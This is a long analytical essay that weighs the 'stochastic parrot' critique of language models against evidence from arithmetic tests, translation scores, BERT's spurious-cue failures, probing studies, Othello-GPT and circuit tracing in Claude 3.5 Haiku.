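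In her post, Bender also answers the objection that parrots only repeat, whereas language models write sentences that nobody has written before. She says that "stochastic" already covers novelty. It does, because even a model trained only on the Bible would soon produce a new verse if it drew its words at random, so new sentences aren't evidence against the phrase. But randomness doesn't explain why so many of the new sentences are correct. A program that drew from 50,000 tokens with equal probability would produce a particular 20-token answer about once in 10^94 attempts. Language models do far better because training has shaped their probabilities. The dispute is about what those probabilities reflect, which the word "stochastic" doesn't specify.

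Bender's one concession in the post is that models trained on both images and text may meet the 2020 definition of understanding, though in a very thin way. The 2020 paper had already exempted such systems, but they are now common. Gyges points out in *Polly Wants a Better Argument* that developers have trained every major frontier model since GPT-4 on more than text. Gyges also counts the rewards used in post-training as grounding, and concludes that these models have access to meaning by the critics' own criterion. Bender and Gyges may therefore agree that some current systems meet the definition but disagree about how fully. Experiments can't refute a definition, but they can show how much a particular system has learned from its images and rewards.

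Much of Bender's recent work is about which words people should use. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and that it lumps together programs for predicting protein shapes, playing chess and matching faces. Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, advise people to describe a system by what its makers and users do with it and to avoid "aggrandizing metaphors about cognition". "Stochastic parrot" fits with this work, and one can read it partly as a proposal for how to talk about language models.

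Evidence can't refute a proposal, but it can show that following the proposal misleads people. Gyges thinks this one does. Someone who believes language models don't work will not prepare for the harms they cause when they do work, such as essays written for students or a government's surveillance of ethnic minorities. *In defense of stochastic parrots*, an essay from February 2026, tries to keep the phrase while avoiding that mistake. It calls the metaphor a nearly perfect description of the models' mechanism, says the models are obviously useful to millions of people, and argues that schools should resist them because students find them so useful for avoiding effort. If the phrase describes only the mechanism, a model's usefulness is not evidence against it.

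### Mitchell's narrower scope

Margaret Mitchell's March 2026 Medium post, *No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot*, applies the phrase to language models, not to whole AI systems. According to *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on “Stochastic Parrots”*, AInauten's summary of her interview with *IEEE Spectrum*, Bender also meant the phrase narrowly, for systems that generate synthetic text and not for all of AI.

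Mitchell says that "stochastic" refers to how language models are trained as well as how they draw words, because the usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts the parameters using randomly chosen batches of text. She says that "parroting" refers to the training task of predicting the next piece of a text. The models parrot small spans according to how probable each is as a continuation, she adds, and developers do not design them to play back whole texts.

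Her distinction between models and systems affects what a demonstration can show. If a chatbot sends a multiplication to a calculator and reports the right answer, this shows that the language model produced a suitable request, but little about its own arithmetic. Post-training is harder to separate out because it changes the same parameters that string prediction set, so nobody can remove it from a finished product to recover the original language model. Even sympathetic writers are unsure how widely the phrase applies. Salvaggio had been describing groups of AI agents as "stochastic flocks", and wrote in Cybernetic Forests' *on flocks* that Mitchell's post had made him hesitate to do so.

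Mitchell also says that the framing "was designed to name" the error people make when they associate fluent language with intelligence and infer that a fluent model must be intelligent. The inference is a bad one, but its conclusion could still be true, so exposing the error doesn't settle whether any particular model is intelligent or understands what it reads. She and her co-authors did answer that question in 2021.

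### The factual sentences of 2021

Bender and colleagues wrote that "no actual language understanding is taking place" when language models take tests of comprehension and common sense, and that altering the test data to remove the spurious cues can show this. This is an empirical claim with a method for checking it. If failing the altered tests is evidence that a model does not understand, then passing them is at least some evidence that it does.

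The paper's next sentence adds a second reason, Bender and Koller's argument that training on form gives a model no access to meaning. A model that passed every altered test would undermine the first reason but not the second. A defender could then keep the conclusion but would have to stop citing the tests as evidence for it.

Gyges thinks the second reason is empty, because its conclusion "is contained in the premises" once one defines meaning as a relation to something outside language. This criticism is slightly unfair, since the definition does not settle how much evidence about meaning a text contains.

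"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) also claims that language models "only have success in tasks that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". This could be either an empirical claim or a definition. If a model succeeds at something new, such as finding the error in a long proof, a critic might accept this as a counterexample, or might conclude that the task could be approached through form all along. If critics always draw the second conclusion, no success can count against the claim. To test it, someone has to say in advance which tasks require more than form.

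### Seven readings of one phrase

The LessWrong post *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* (2026) makes the most systematic attempt to separate the claims. It lists seven and judges whether each is still alive:

| Reading | What it claims about language models | The post's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Markovian | They only apply statistics about which token follows which | Dead, and never alive |
| Optimization-artifact | Their apparent competence is a surface pattern that will collapse on unfamiliar problems | Ill or dead |
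| Unreasoning | Their answers may be right, but the process behind them is not reasoning | Ill or dead |
| Frozen | They cannot really revise a belief, because their parameters are fixed after training | Dead |
| Teleological | They have no goals of their own | Ill |
| Social normative | They cannot answer for what they assert | "Caged and unkillable" |
| Spiritual | They lack consciousness, a soul or some other non-computational ingredient | Unkillable |

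According to the post, the 2021 paper combines the unreasoning, optimization-artifact and social normative readings, while its talk of "haphazardly stitching" sounds Markovian. In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state. A transformer with a fixed window is a Markov chain in the strict mathematical sense, because its next-token probabilities depend only on the text in the window, although the post says that language models are not Markov chains. Such a transformer cannot be a table of counts, however, because with 50,000 possible tokens and GPT-3's window of 2,048, there are 50,000^2048 ways to fill the window, a number with more than 9,600 digits. Bender and colleagues knew that transformers are not n-gram models, so if they made a mistake, it was in how they characterized the calculation.

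The optimization-artifact reading is the easiest to test, because it predicts failure on unfamiliar problems. The unreasoning reading is testable only if its holder says what reasoning requires. The post gives the example of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who thinks reasoning requires explicit manipulation of symbols, which researchers can look for inside a network. Someone who won't name any process that would count has moved to the spiritual reading, which no capability could refute. The same can happen with goals if a critic dismisses every goal a system appears to pursue as not genuine.

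The post accepts that no amount of engineering could refute the social normative reading, but argues that this reading proves less than people suppose. If reasoning requires someone who can answer for the reasons given, a model that nobody can hold to account does not reason. That would be a fact about the model's standing among people, not about which problems it can solve. Ray and Guest would not regard this as a retreat. For them the issue was always how the models work and at whose expense, not whether they work, so they reject better performance as a reason to revise the critique.

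The list of seven readings omits the main point of the octopus story, which is that a model's words lack any connection to things outside language. That claim needs to be a separate reading, because a system could reason well, pursue goals and revise its beliefs without any such connection.

### The post's account of in-context learning

The post's case against the frozen reading rests on in-context learning, in which a user puts a few worked examples into the prompt and the model continues the pattern without any change to its parameters. For example, given several English words with their French translations and then one more English word, the model supplies the French. The post's claim that Bender and colleagues could not have seen this evidence because it appeared after their paper is historically wrong.

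Bender and colleagues cite *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3 and made in-context learning its main subject. On a quiz called TriviaQA, GPT-3 got 64.3% of the answers right with no examples and 71.2% with several. Bender and colleagues mention "few-shot, one-shot or even zero-shot learning", but they describe it as retraining a model on very small datasets. That is wrong for GPT-3, because Brown and colleagues did no retraining, and in the zero-shot case there are no examples to retrain on.

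The error matters less than it might seem. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 was learning a new task from the examples or recognizing one from its training. The 2021 paper also never claimed that a model cannot revise its beliefs. Its closest point was a concern that developers could not afford to retrain large models often enough to keep up with social change.

### The charge that critics switch readings

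*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* borrows the researcher Andrew Critch's term "conflationary alliance", which means a group of people who seem to agree because they use one word for different things. One critic may call language models "stochastic parrots" because they think the models are simple, and another because they think nobody is accountable for them. According to the post, a critic who has lost the argument about one meaning can also switch to another without acknowledging it, though not necessarily on purpose.

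The post supports the first part of this better than the second. It shows that the 2021 paper's co-authors have since taken different positions, but not that any of them switched between readings. To show that, it would need an example of one person defending one reading, facing evidence against it, and then defending another without acknowledging the change.

However, it is easy to find texts that mix these readings. *In defense of stochastic parrots* first describes training as adding entries to a "statistical word ledger", which suggests the Markovian reading, although it acknowledges that this is a simplification. It then says that we can describe the models as parroting because there is no conscious creature inside the servers, which is the spiritual reading. Evidence about how transformers calculate would count against the ledger description but would have no bearing on whether a conscious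 creature is present. A reader who accepts the essay's conclusion may not notice that it depends on two separate claims.

### Salvaggio's line-by-line reading

Salvaggio's close reading, from October 2026, shows how one reader can treat a sentence as empirical while another treats it as nearly definitional. The sentence denies that a model's text is grounded in an intent to communicate, in a model of the world, or in a model of what the reader is thinking. Salvaggio stresses that its subject is the *text*, so the claim is about what the text is grounded in and leaves open what the whole system contains.

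On intent, he says that he writes because he has something to tell people, whereas a model writes only when prompted, and that any intent behind its text belongs to the company that built it. On the world, he allows that a language model might have a model of "its *own* world", a closed system made of the patterns in how people write. He imagines a chatbot that checks live data to see whether a train has left. He grants that the data makes the chatbot more useful, but thinks it changes little about meaning, because the state of the train reaches the model as more text.

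A person who reads a departure board also learns about the train from text. The difference must be either that the person has seen trains and can walk to the platform, or that the person *means* something by saying that the train has left. Cameras and robots could make up for the first difference, but no data feed could make up for the second, and neither could finding an accurate map of the railway inside the network. Salvaggio's reading leans towards the second, which protects the sentence from being refuted by evidence about world models but also means that it is no longer a claim about them.

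He finds an "easy rebuttal" to the next sentence, which says that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. The rebuttal is that much of the web consists of people doing just that. He answers that the data preserve the words of those exchanges but not the intent, and he compares a model to a dog, which can go to church but cannot be Catholic. Being Catholic depends on standing in a community, so nothing a dog does in church could make it Catholic. If meaning something is like that too, a model's performance is irrelevant to whether it means anything, and so are the altered tests that the 2021 paper relied on.

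### Five claims

People use "stochastic parrot" to make different claims, so one person may be right that evidence has refuted it and another may be right that no evidence could. The table separates five common ones.

The claim about recombination is testable only if its defenders say how large the pieces are. Mitchell speaks of "smaller spans" of text. If a span can be a single token, everything anyone writes in English is a recombination, and no evidence could count against the claim. If the pieces are longer passages or known solution methods, researchers can check whether the training data contained them.

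Bender and colleagues tied the risks of synthetic text closely to the fact that it can enter a conversation without anyone being accountable for it. This claim is partly factual, since one can find out whether a company or person answers for a chatbot's statements. It also includes the normative claim that someone should.

| Claim | Kind | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| **No meaning by definition.** The text means nothing, because meaning requires an intent or a tie to the world that a language model lacks. | Definitional | No test score. One can argue for a better definition of meaning, or show that a particular system satisfies this one. |
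| **No world model.** The network contains no internal model of what the text is about. | Empirical | A structure inside the network that matches part of the world, and that changes the output in the expected way when researchers alter it. |
| **Certain tasks out of reach.** A system that has learned only form will fail at tasks that need understanding. | Empirical, if critics name the tasks in advance | Reliable success at those tasks, on new examples without spurious cues. For the original claim, the system must be a pure language model. |
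| **Only recombination.** The output consists of pieces of the training data, joined according to probability. | Empirical if the size of the pieces is stated, otherwise definitional | Correct results that the training data did not contain and that joining pieces of the stated size would not explain. |
| **Nobody accountable for the text.** It enters conversations without anyone answering for its truth, and this is wrong. | Normative, with a factual part | On the facts, a person or company that does answer for it. On the norm, an argument that such text needs nobody to answer for it. Better performance does not count. |

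## How have the critics' specific predictions fared?

In 2020 Bender and Koller named several tasks that a pure language model should be unable to do. Researchers have since tested systems on most of these tasks or similar ones. A success counts against the 2020 argument only if the system was a pure language model. The 2021 paper relied more on experiments in which BERT failed without spurious cues, and researchers have followed up on those experiments too.

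### Adding three and five

The boldest prediction is in an appendix to the 2020 paper. Bender and Koller had GPT-2 continue the words "Three plus five equals" five times. Four continuations began with a number (seven, six, ten and five), and the other had no number and drifted into a scene between two characters. Bender and Koller concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM".

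OpenAI had already announced GPT-3 when they presented the paper in July 2020. GPT-3 was a pure language model like GPT-2, with about 226 times as many parameters as the version Bender and Koller used. Brown and colleagues had tested its arithmetic, and *a survey on GPT-3* (2022) reproduces their scores:

| Problem | Correct with no worked examples in the prompt | Correct with several examples |
|---|---|---|
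| 2-digit addition | 76.9% | 100% |
| 3-digit addition | 34.2% | 80.4% |
| 4-digit addition | 4.0% | 25.5% |
| 5-digit addition | 0.7% | 9.3% |
| 2-digit multiplication | 19.8% | 29.2% |

The two-digit test drew its numbers from 0 to 99, so it covered sums as small as three plus five. The prediction was already wrong before the conference took place.

Critics could attribute GPT-3's success on two-digit addition to memorization, since there are only 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 and the web contains a lot of arithmetic. Memorization is a much less plausible explanation for its 80% score on three-digit addition. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 of their three-digit problems and found only 17, too few to explain that score.

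The drop in scores for longer numbers is a better argument for the critics, because someone who knows how to carry a digit can add five-digit numbers with a little more care. In a small case study, *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) likewise found that GPT-3 handled numbers up to 1,000 but got only isolated cases right beyond that. Formatting explains some of the drop. Users soon noticed that GPT-3 added long numbers far better when they wrote them with commas, which change how the program splits a number into tokens. The 9.3% score is also far above chance, because the sum of two five-digit numbers can take about 180,000 values. But GPT-3 had clearly not learned addition as a rule that works at any length. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) reports that Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, had not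 learned general rules for addition either.

Critics can also argue that printing "eight" is different from interpreting a sentence about numbers. That may be true, but then GPT-2's wrong answers weren't evidence for their view either. Reasoning models now prove research theorems, but their success doesn't test this prediction because their developers rewarded them for correct answers.

### The bear and the sticks

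Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would fail when A asked how to fight off a bear with a couple of sticks. They tested this on GPT-2 by having it continue a story in which Robinson shouts for help and a survivalist starts to answer. They printed the first five continuations without picking out the best. In one, the survivalist tells Robinson to take a stick, punch the bear and run to the store. Another recommends strapping the sticks to one's chest. A third suggests holding them over one's head, after which "Your heart will stop and you will not feel fear." One mentions a gun that Robinson doesn't have, and one offers only the hashtag #YouCanDoIt before turning into a news report about a three-foot grizzly. Bender and Koller also tried Crocodile Dundee in place of the survivalist, and he advised hugging the bear and dying.

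"Climbing towards NLU" reported that GPT-2 gave nonsensical advice when asked how to fend off a bear with sticks. It explained that GPT-2 had learned which actions appear near bears and sticks in text, but didn't know what any of the words meant. However, a small network that had not yet learned enough would produce the same kind of nonsense. GPT-3 did better in 2020, and current chatbots usually give sensible advice. Since GPT-3 was trained on the same task as GPT-2, more text and a bigger network must have supplied at least some of what was missing.

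This is weaker evidence than the arithmetic because nobody said in advance what a correct answer would be. In North America, the usual advice is to fight back if a black bear attacks and to play dead if a grizzly does. Waving sticks could therefore save A from a black bear but provoke a grizzly, and A doesn't say which kind of bear it is.

Critics can also point out that GPT-3 was trained on much of the web, including advice for campers, while the octopus saw only the messages of two islanders. A good answer from GPT-3 might be a paraphrase of a park leaflet. A fairer test would give a pure language model an emergency that no leaflet covers. Most of the good answers people see today come from chatbots, which have also been trained on human ratings of helpfulness.

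### Learning what programs do

In the Java case, a model trains only on code and then has to run a program. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, built a similar case on a smaller scale using Karel, a teaching language whose commands steer a robot around a grid. They allowed five commands: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up.

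Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands and ran each one on five random 8×8 grids. Each training text showed the five grids before and after the run, but not at any point in between, followed by the program. They then trained a 350-million-parameter transformer from scratch on these texts. It was a pure language model, trained only to predict the next token, and had seen no ordinary English.

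On new sets of five before-and-after grids, the finished model wrote a program that worked for all five in 92.4% of cases. Nearly all the improvement came in the last quarter of training. For the first half, about 10% of its programs were correct. By the three-quarter mark it was writing varied programs that resembled the training data, but only about 25% were correct.

Jin and Rinard tested whether the model kept track of the robot as it wrote. They trained probes to read three things from the model's internal activity after each command: the robot's position, the direction it faced, and whether an obstacle stood in front of it. Averaged over the three, the simplest probe scored 63.2% and the most powerful 82.3%. In the second half of training, these scores and the share of correct programs rose together.

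Probes are open to an obvious objection, because researchers train them on the right answers. The network might store nothing more than the starting grids and a list of the commands so far, and the probe might have learned to work out the robot's position from that list. Jin and Rinard tested this by changing what the commands mean. In one version, "turn left" and "turn right" trade places. In another, every command gets a different meaning, so that "turn right" moves the robot forward. They worked out where the robot would have been under the new rules and trained new probes to find *that* in the same internal activity. A bare list of commands would suit the new rules as well as the real ones, so the scores should stay the same. They fell:

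| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | Every command reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| Small neural network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Larger neural network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The table supports Jin and Rinard's conclusion that the network holds more than a list. However, the strongest probe lost only 6.2 points when every command had the wrong meaning, so much of the 82.3% may be due to the probe itself. Swapping left and right is also a mild test, because the robot's false path mirrors the true one unless an obstacle gets in the way.

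Jin and Rinard also suggest that the network represents where the robot will be after commands it has not yet written. The evidence for that is thin. Two commands ahead, the best probe scored 77.3%, while assuming that nothing would change scored 75.6%.

This experiment doesn't refute the strict Java prediction. Jin and Rinard's training data included five pairs of sample inputs and outputs for every program, while Bender and Koller's imaginary data had none. Jin and Rinard's model also wrote programs to fit given results, whereas the Java test requires predicting the results of a given program. But the experiment is evidence against Bender and Koller's condition that a developer must first equip the system to interpret unit tests. Jin and Rinard only put the examples in the text, and the model learned to use them through next-token prediction alone. Since real code comes with unit tests,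 the strict prediction applies to hardly any model that a company would build.

### Matching words to pictures

Bender and Koller's other case was a system that learns from English text and, separately, from photographs. They held that, for such a system, the form of English "does not include any information" about which things outside language a speaker may be referring to. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) tested something close to this in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*. They took existing vision models and language models and tried to match names to kinds of picture without using any picture paired with its name.

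A vision model turns an image into a vector, and a language model does the same with a description. One cannot compare the two vectors directly, but one can compare distances. Cats are closer to dogs than to aeroplanes in both models. Let X_ij be the distance between picture categories i and j, and Y_ij the distance between names i and j. The program looks for the assignment π of names to pictures that makes this sum as small as possible:

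Σ_ij l(X_ij, Y_π(i)π(j))

Here l measures how much two distances differ. With ten categories there are 10! (3,628,800) possible assignments, few enough for a computer to try them all. Schnaus and colleagues wrote a faster search for larger sets.

Random assignment gets 10% right on average, and most of the vision models did better. The best, DINOv2, had learned from images without captions or labels. It reached 80% on one standard set of ten categories and 100% on another. In those tests the researchers had already sorted the images by category, so the method only had to match names to the groups. In a harder test, a clustering program sorted the images into ten groups instead. With DINOv2, the method then named 51.1% of the images correctly using one language model and 37.3% using another.

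These results are hard to reconcile with "any information". The distances between words contain enough information to match them to the right pictures well above chance, at least for things like cats and aeroplanes. It is much less clear how far this extends. For sets of more than ten categories, Schnaus and colleagues chose categories on which the vision and language models already agreed, and finding those requires knowing the correct pairing. Even then, accuracy was high mainly for sets of fewer than 40. Some ideas, such as freedom of speech, have no obvious picture. The search's running time also grows with the fifth power of the number of categories, so doubling the number makes the search take 32 times as long.

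Critics can fairly reply that the two language models behind the results above were trained on more than string prediction. They had received further training on pairs of related sentences, including pairs of captions that people had written for the same photograph, which gave them indirect information about what things look like. A test with a model trained only on string prediction would be more convincing. Bender and Koller's own test, counting the jumping dogs in a picture, was also much harder and can't be passed just by matching ten nouns to ten sets of photographs.

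### Translation without translated texts

Bender and Koller raised one possible counterexample themselves. In 2018, researchers built translation systems from separate texts in two languages, with no translated sentences to learn from. Bender and Koller wrote that if such systems ever became as accurate as those that learn from human translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they added that accurate translation might not require understanding after all, so no translation result could force them to give up the conclusion. Still, one can check whether any system has reached the accuracy they specified.

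GPT-3 scored higher than specialized systems when translating French and German into English, but much lower when translating out of English. The usual measure is BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human one. With a few examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 39.2 from French to English, against 35.0 for the best specialized system in *a survey on GPT-3*, and 40.6 against 40.2 from German to English. It scored 32.6 against 45.6 from English to French and 29.7 against 41.2 from English to German. GPT-3 probably did better into English because most of its training text was English.

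But GPT-3 had not learned from separate texts alone, because many web pages give the same content in two languages. *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared models trained from scratch with and without documents that mix languages. Removing these documents, which made up 2% of the text, cut BLEU scores by 56%. Only about one in seven of them contained actual translations, but restoring just those, roughly 0.3% of the text, brought the model back to 91% of its original score. Continued training on translated text also helps, by between 9% and 140% for the Llama models in *Massively Multilingual Adaptation of Large Language Models Using Bilingual Translation Data* (2025).

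By Bender and Koller's own standard, then, these results do not reach the threshold. The critics' position is still a little awkward. A page paired with its translation links one expression to another, not to an intent, so it is only more form, and on the 2020 argument more form should not help a system learn meaning. Anyone who thinks good translation takes some grasp of meaning therefore has to count GPT-3's results in translating into English against the argument. They can avoid this by denying that translation takes such a grasp, but then poor machine translation isn't evidence of missing understanding either. In the experiment with mixed-language documents, models trained without them still answered questions across languages about as well, which fits neither side's simplest account.

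### BERT and the spurious cues

In 2021, the critics' strongest experimental evidence came from two 2019 studies of BERT. In one, Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao tested whether BERT could choose the assumption that makes an argument work. For example, one argument was that Google is not a harmful monopoly because people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT's best score was 77%, three points below that of untrained people.

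Niven and Kao found that words such as "not" appeared more often in the right answers, so they added a mirrored version of every question. In the mirrored Google question, Google *is* a harmful monopoly, and the assumption that was wrong becomes right. With the mirrored questions included, these words occur equally often in right and wrong answers. BERT's best score fell to 53%, where guessing gives 50%.

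Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen tested whether BERT could tell if one sentence follows from another. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor", but the second sentence uses only words from the first. BERT had learned to treat such overlap as a sign that the second sentence follows. It scored about 84% on the ordinary test but, as Bender and Koller report, well below chance on sentences designed to defeat this shortcut.

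The failure was less uniform than it first looked. McCoy and other colleagues later trained BERT on the same labelled sentences 100 times, changing only the random choices made during training. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test. On pairs where the doctor and the lawyer swap roles, as in "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", they scored anywhere from 0% to 66%. Scores on the ordinary test therefore didn't show whether a version always used the shortcut or often avoided it. This supports the critics' complaint about test scores, but it also means that one failed run is weak evidence of how the next will perform.

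Larger models do better. Chenglei Si and colleagues reported in 2022 that GPT-3, given some examples in its prompt, lost only a few points when they moved it from the ordinary sentence pairs to McCoy's, while smaller models trained on thousands of labelled pairs lost more than ten. OpenAI was by then offering several models under the GPT-3 name, some of them post-trained, so this is only partial evidence about pure language models. The original GPT-3 has a mixed record on tests of word meaning. It correctly answered 65.2% of a set of analogy questions from an American college entrance exam, where the average applicant got 57%. Brown and colleagues found that it did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Other users then got it above 70% by rewording the prompt, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks the ability being tested.

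Critics could reasonably object that the altered tests have been public since 2019, so later models may have seen them in training, or that a larger model may have found subtler cues. Writing new tests would address both worries. Critics could also correctly say that the success of today's chatbots leaves the 2020 argument untouched, because post-training and labelled data teach a model more than form. But BERT's failures fall outside the argument for the same reason. Niven and Kao, like McCoy and his colleagues, trained BERT on thousands of labelled examples before testing it, and Bender and Koller explicitly exempt systems with such training.

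## Do language models contain models of the world?

Researchers can test the 2021 paper's remark about "any model of the world" if it is read as a claim about the inside of a network. They look for a world model, an internal representation whose structure matches some part of the world and which the system uses to produce its output. Showing that the structure matches requires different evidence from showing that the system uses it.

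### Reading and changing a network's internal activity

As a transformer processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. A probe is a simple program that predicts some fact about the input from such a list. For example, to test whether a network encodes if a noun is singular or plural, a researcher runs it on thousands of sentences, saves the numbers at each noun, and trains the probe on most of them, labelled with the right answers. If the probe then does well on the remaining sentences, the numbers contain information about singular and plural. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes this as one of the main methods for analysing language models, but also reviews its limitations.

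One of them is the problem that Jin and Rinard faced with their robot: the probe may do the work itself. A linear probe only multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results, but a nonlinear probe is a small neural network and can do much more. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), by Hewitt and Liang, introduced a check for this. They gave each word a random label that it kept throughout, so that "dog" might always be a 7. The network cannot have learned these labels, so any success at guessing them is the probe's own. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

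selectivity = accuracy on the real property − accuracy on the random labels

A probe that scores 95% on the real property and 90% on random labels has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its 95% accuracy is poor evidence about the network. In Hewitt and Liang's tests on parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than nonlinear ones of similar accuracy. The problem remains, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of this research, repeats the warning.

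Even a selective probe shows only that the information is present. The pitch of a car's engine carries information about its speed, but playing a recording of a higher pitch would not make the car go faster. To find out whether a network uses a representation, researchers stop the calculation partway, alter the numbers so that the probe gives a different answer, and let the calculation continue. If the output changes to fit the altered fact, the representation helps to cause the output.

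### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment of this kind, from 2022, uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs all over the board.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on transcripts of Othello games. Each transcript lists the squares played, such as C5 or F4, in order. There are 60 possible tokens, one for each square except the four central ones, which are filled at the start. The researchers gave the network no rules, no board, and no information about which squares are adjacent. They trained it only to predict the next token, so it is a pure language model for a very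 small language.

Li and colleagues trained one version of their model on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games. On new games, the first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, the second's 5.17%, and an untrained network's 93.29%. To rule out memorization, they trained a version on games that never opened with C5, which left out a quarter of all possible games. Its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

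They then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white after a given series of moves. The table shows the share of squares that each kind of probe got wrong in the layer where it did best:

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

An error rate of 1.7% is about one wrong square per board. The untrained network serves as a control. It processes the same moves, but the nonlinear probe gets a quarter of the squares wrong when applied to it, so the probe cannot be working out the board by itself.

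For the causal test, Li and colleagues picked a disc and adjusted the network's numbers until the probe classified the disc as the other colour. They repeated this in each later layer, because those layers partly restored the original colour from the list of moves. Then they compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If that board had eight legal moves, for example, they took the network's top eight predictions and counted both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. The network averaged 2.68 errors per case without the intervention and 0.12 with it.

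In another 1,000 cases, the altered board was one that no legal game can reach, and errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network cannot have encountered those positions in training, so memorizing which moves tend to follow which transcripts does not explain the result. For this small world, the experiment provides both kinds of evidence, because the network contains a structure that matches the board and its predictions change accordingly when someone alters that structure.

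Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) explained the linear probes' poor scores in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They found that Li and colleagues had probed for the wrong property. The network tracks which discs belong to the player whose turn it is and which belong to the opponent, rather than which are black and which are white. This makes the rule for a legal move the same for both players. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on that distinction, accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%. Since a linear probe can do little calculation of its own, the result also makes it much less plausible that the probe, rather than the network, works out the state of the board. It also shows that a probe's failure to find a property is only weak evidence that the network doesn't represent it.

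Nanda and colleagues could now change a disc's owner on the model's internal board by adding a single vector in each layer, which cut prediction errors from 2.72 to 0.10. They could also erase a disc from that board, and the model's predictions again changed to match.

But they also found that the network's internal board doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of a game, the network often worked out the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board, so it must have had another way to find them. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Changing the internal board still changed the predictions at that stage, so the network seems to use both methods.

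Othello is a very favourable case for learning a world model. The list of moves determines the board exactly, and 20 million random games cover the game's possibilities far more evenly than the web covers the world.

### Places and times

Researchers soon looked for similar structures in models trained on ordinary text, and some evidence already existed. Li and colleagues cite a study by Mostafa Abdou and others from 2021, the year the parrot paper was published, which found that BERT's internal activity for colour words corresponds geometrically to a standard three-dimensional map of colours.

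In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark examined Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. *From Tokens to States* (2026) summarises their result as showing that the models contain linear representations of geographic space and calendar time. This means a linear probe can estimate where a place is from the model's internal activity for the place's name. Latitude is a fact about the Earth, and a model could learn it from text only because people write differently about places that are near each other than about places that are far apart. Bender and Koller thought this kind of trace was too faint to be useful.

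The probes alone don't show that Llama-2 uses this map when someone asks it for directions. Similarly, *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) cites an argument that a model may not be able to use representations it builds from its prompt when making later predictions. According to the paper's title, though, a few worked examples can get a model to use them.

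### Tracing a commercial model

By 2025 researchers could trace parts of the calculation in a commercial chatbot. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published that March, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the AI company Anthropic had released the previous October. The model had been post-trained, so the findings do not directly show what string prediction teaches by itself.

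Units in a network usually take part in many unrelated tasks, which makes them hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore built a substitute for part of the model out of 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at any moment. Many features respond to one recognizable thing, such as Texas. The researchers traced which features activate which others, and tested the resulting hypotheses by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

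Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin", which it might have memorized. But Lindsey and colleagues found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". When they suppressed the Dallas features, it named other state capitals. The model also used a direct shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin".

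This is a world model in a modest sense. The network contains something that stands for Texas, correctly connected to a city and a capital, and the network's answer depends on it. But models do not easily learn such connections from string prediction. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, on a two-step question whose facts were all in the prompt. Three sentences gave three people's birth years, and three more each said that one person was born in the same year as another. The model had to follow one link and report the year. None of the models reliably beat guessing, which would score 33.3%. Commercial models have had much more training, and Haiku was recalling well-known facts, so the two results are compatible. But the test suggests that a model of the size tested can learn many facts from text without learning to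 combine new ones reliably.

Lindsey and colleagues also studied how Haiku writes rhymes. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. The researchers had expected the model to improvise until the last word and then choose one that rhymed. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green" there, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green".

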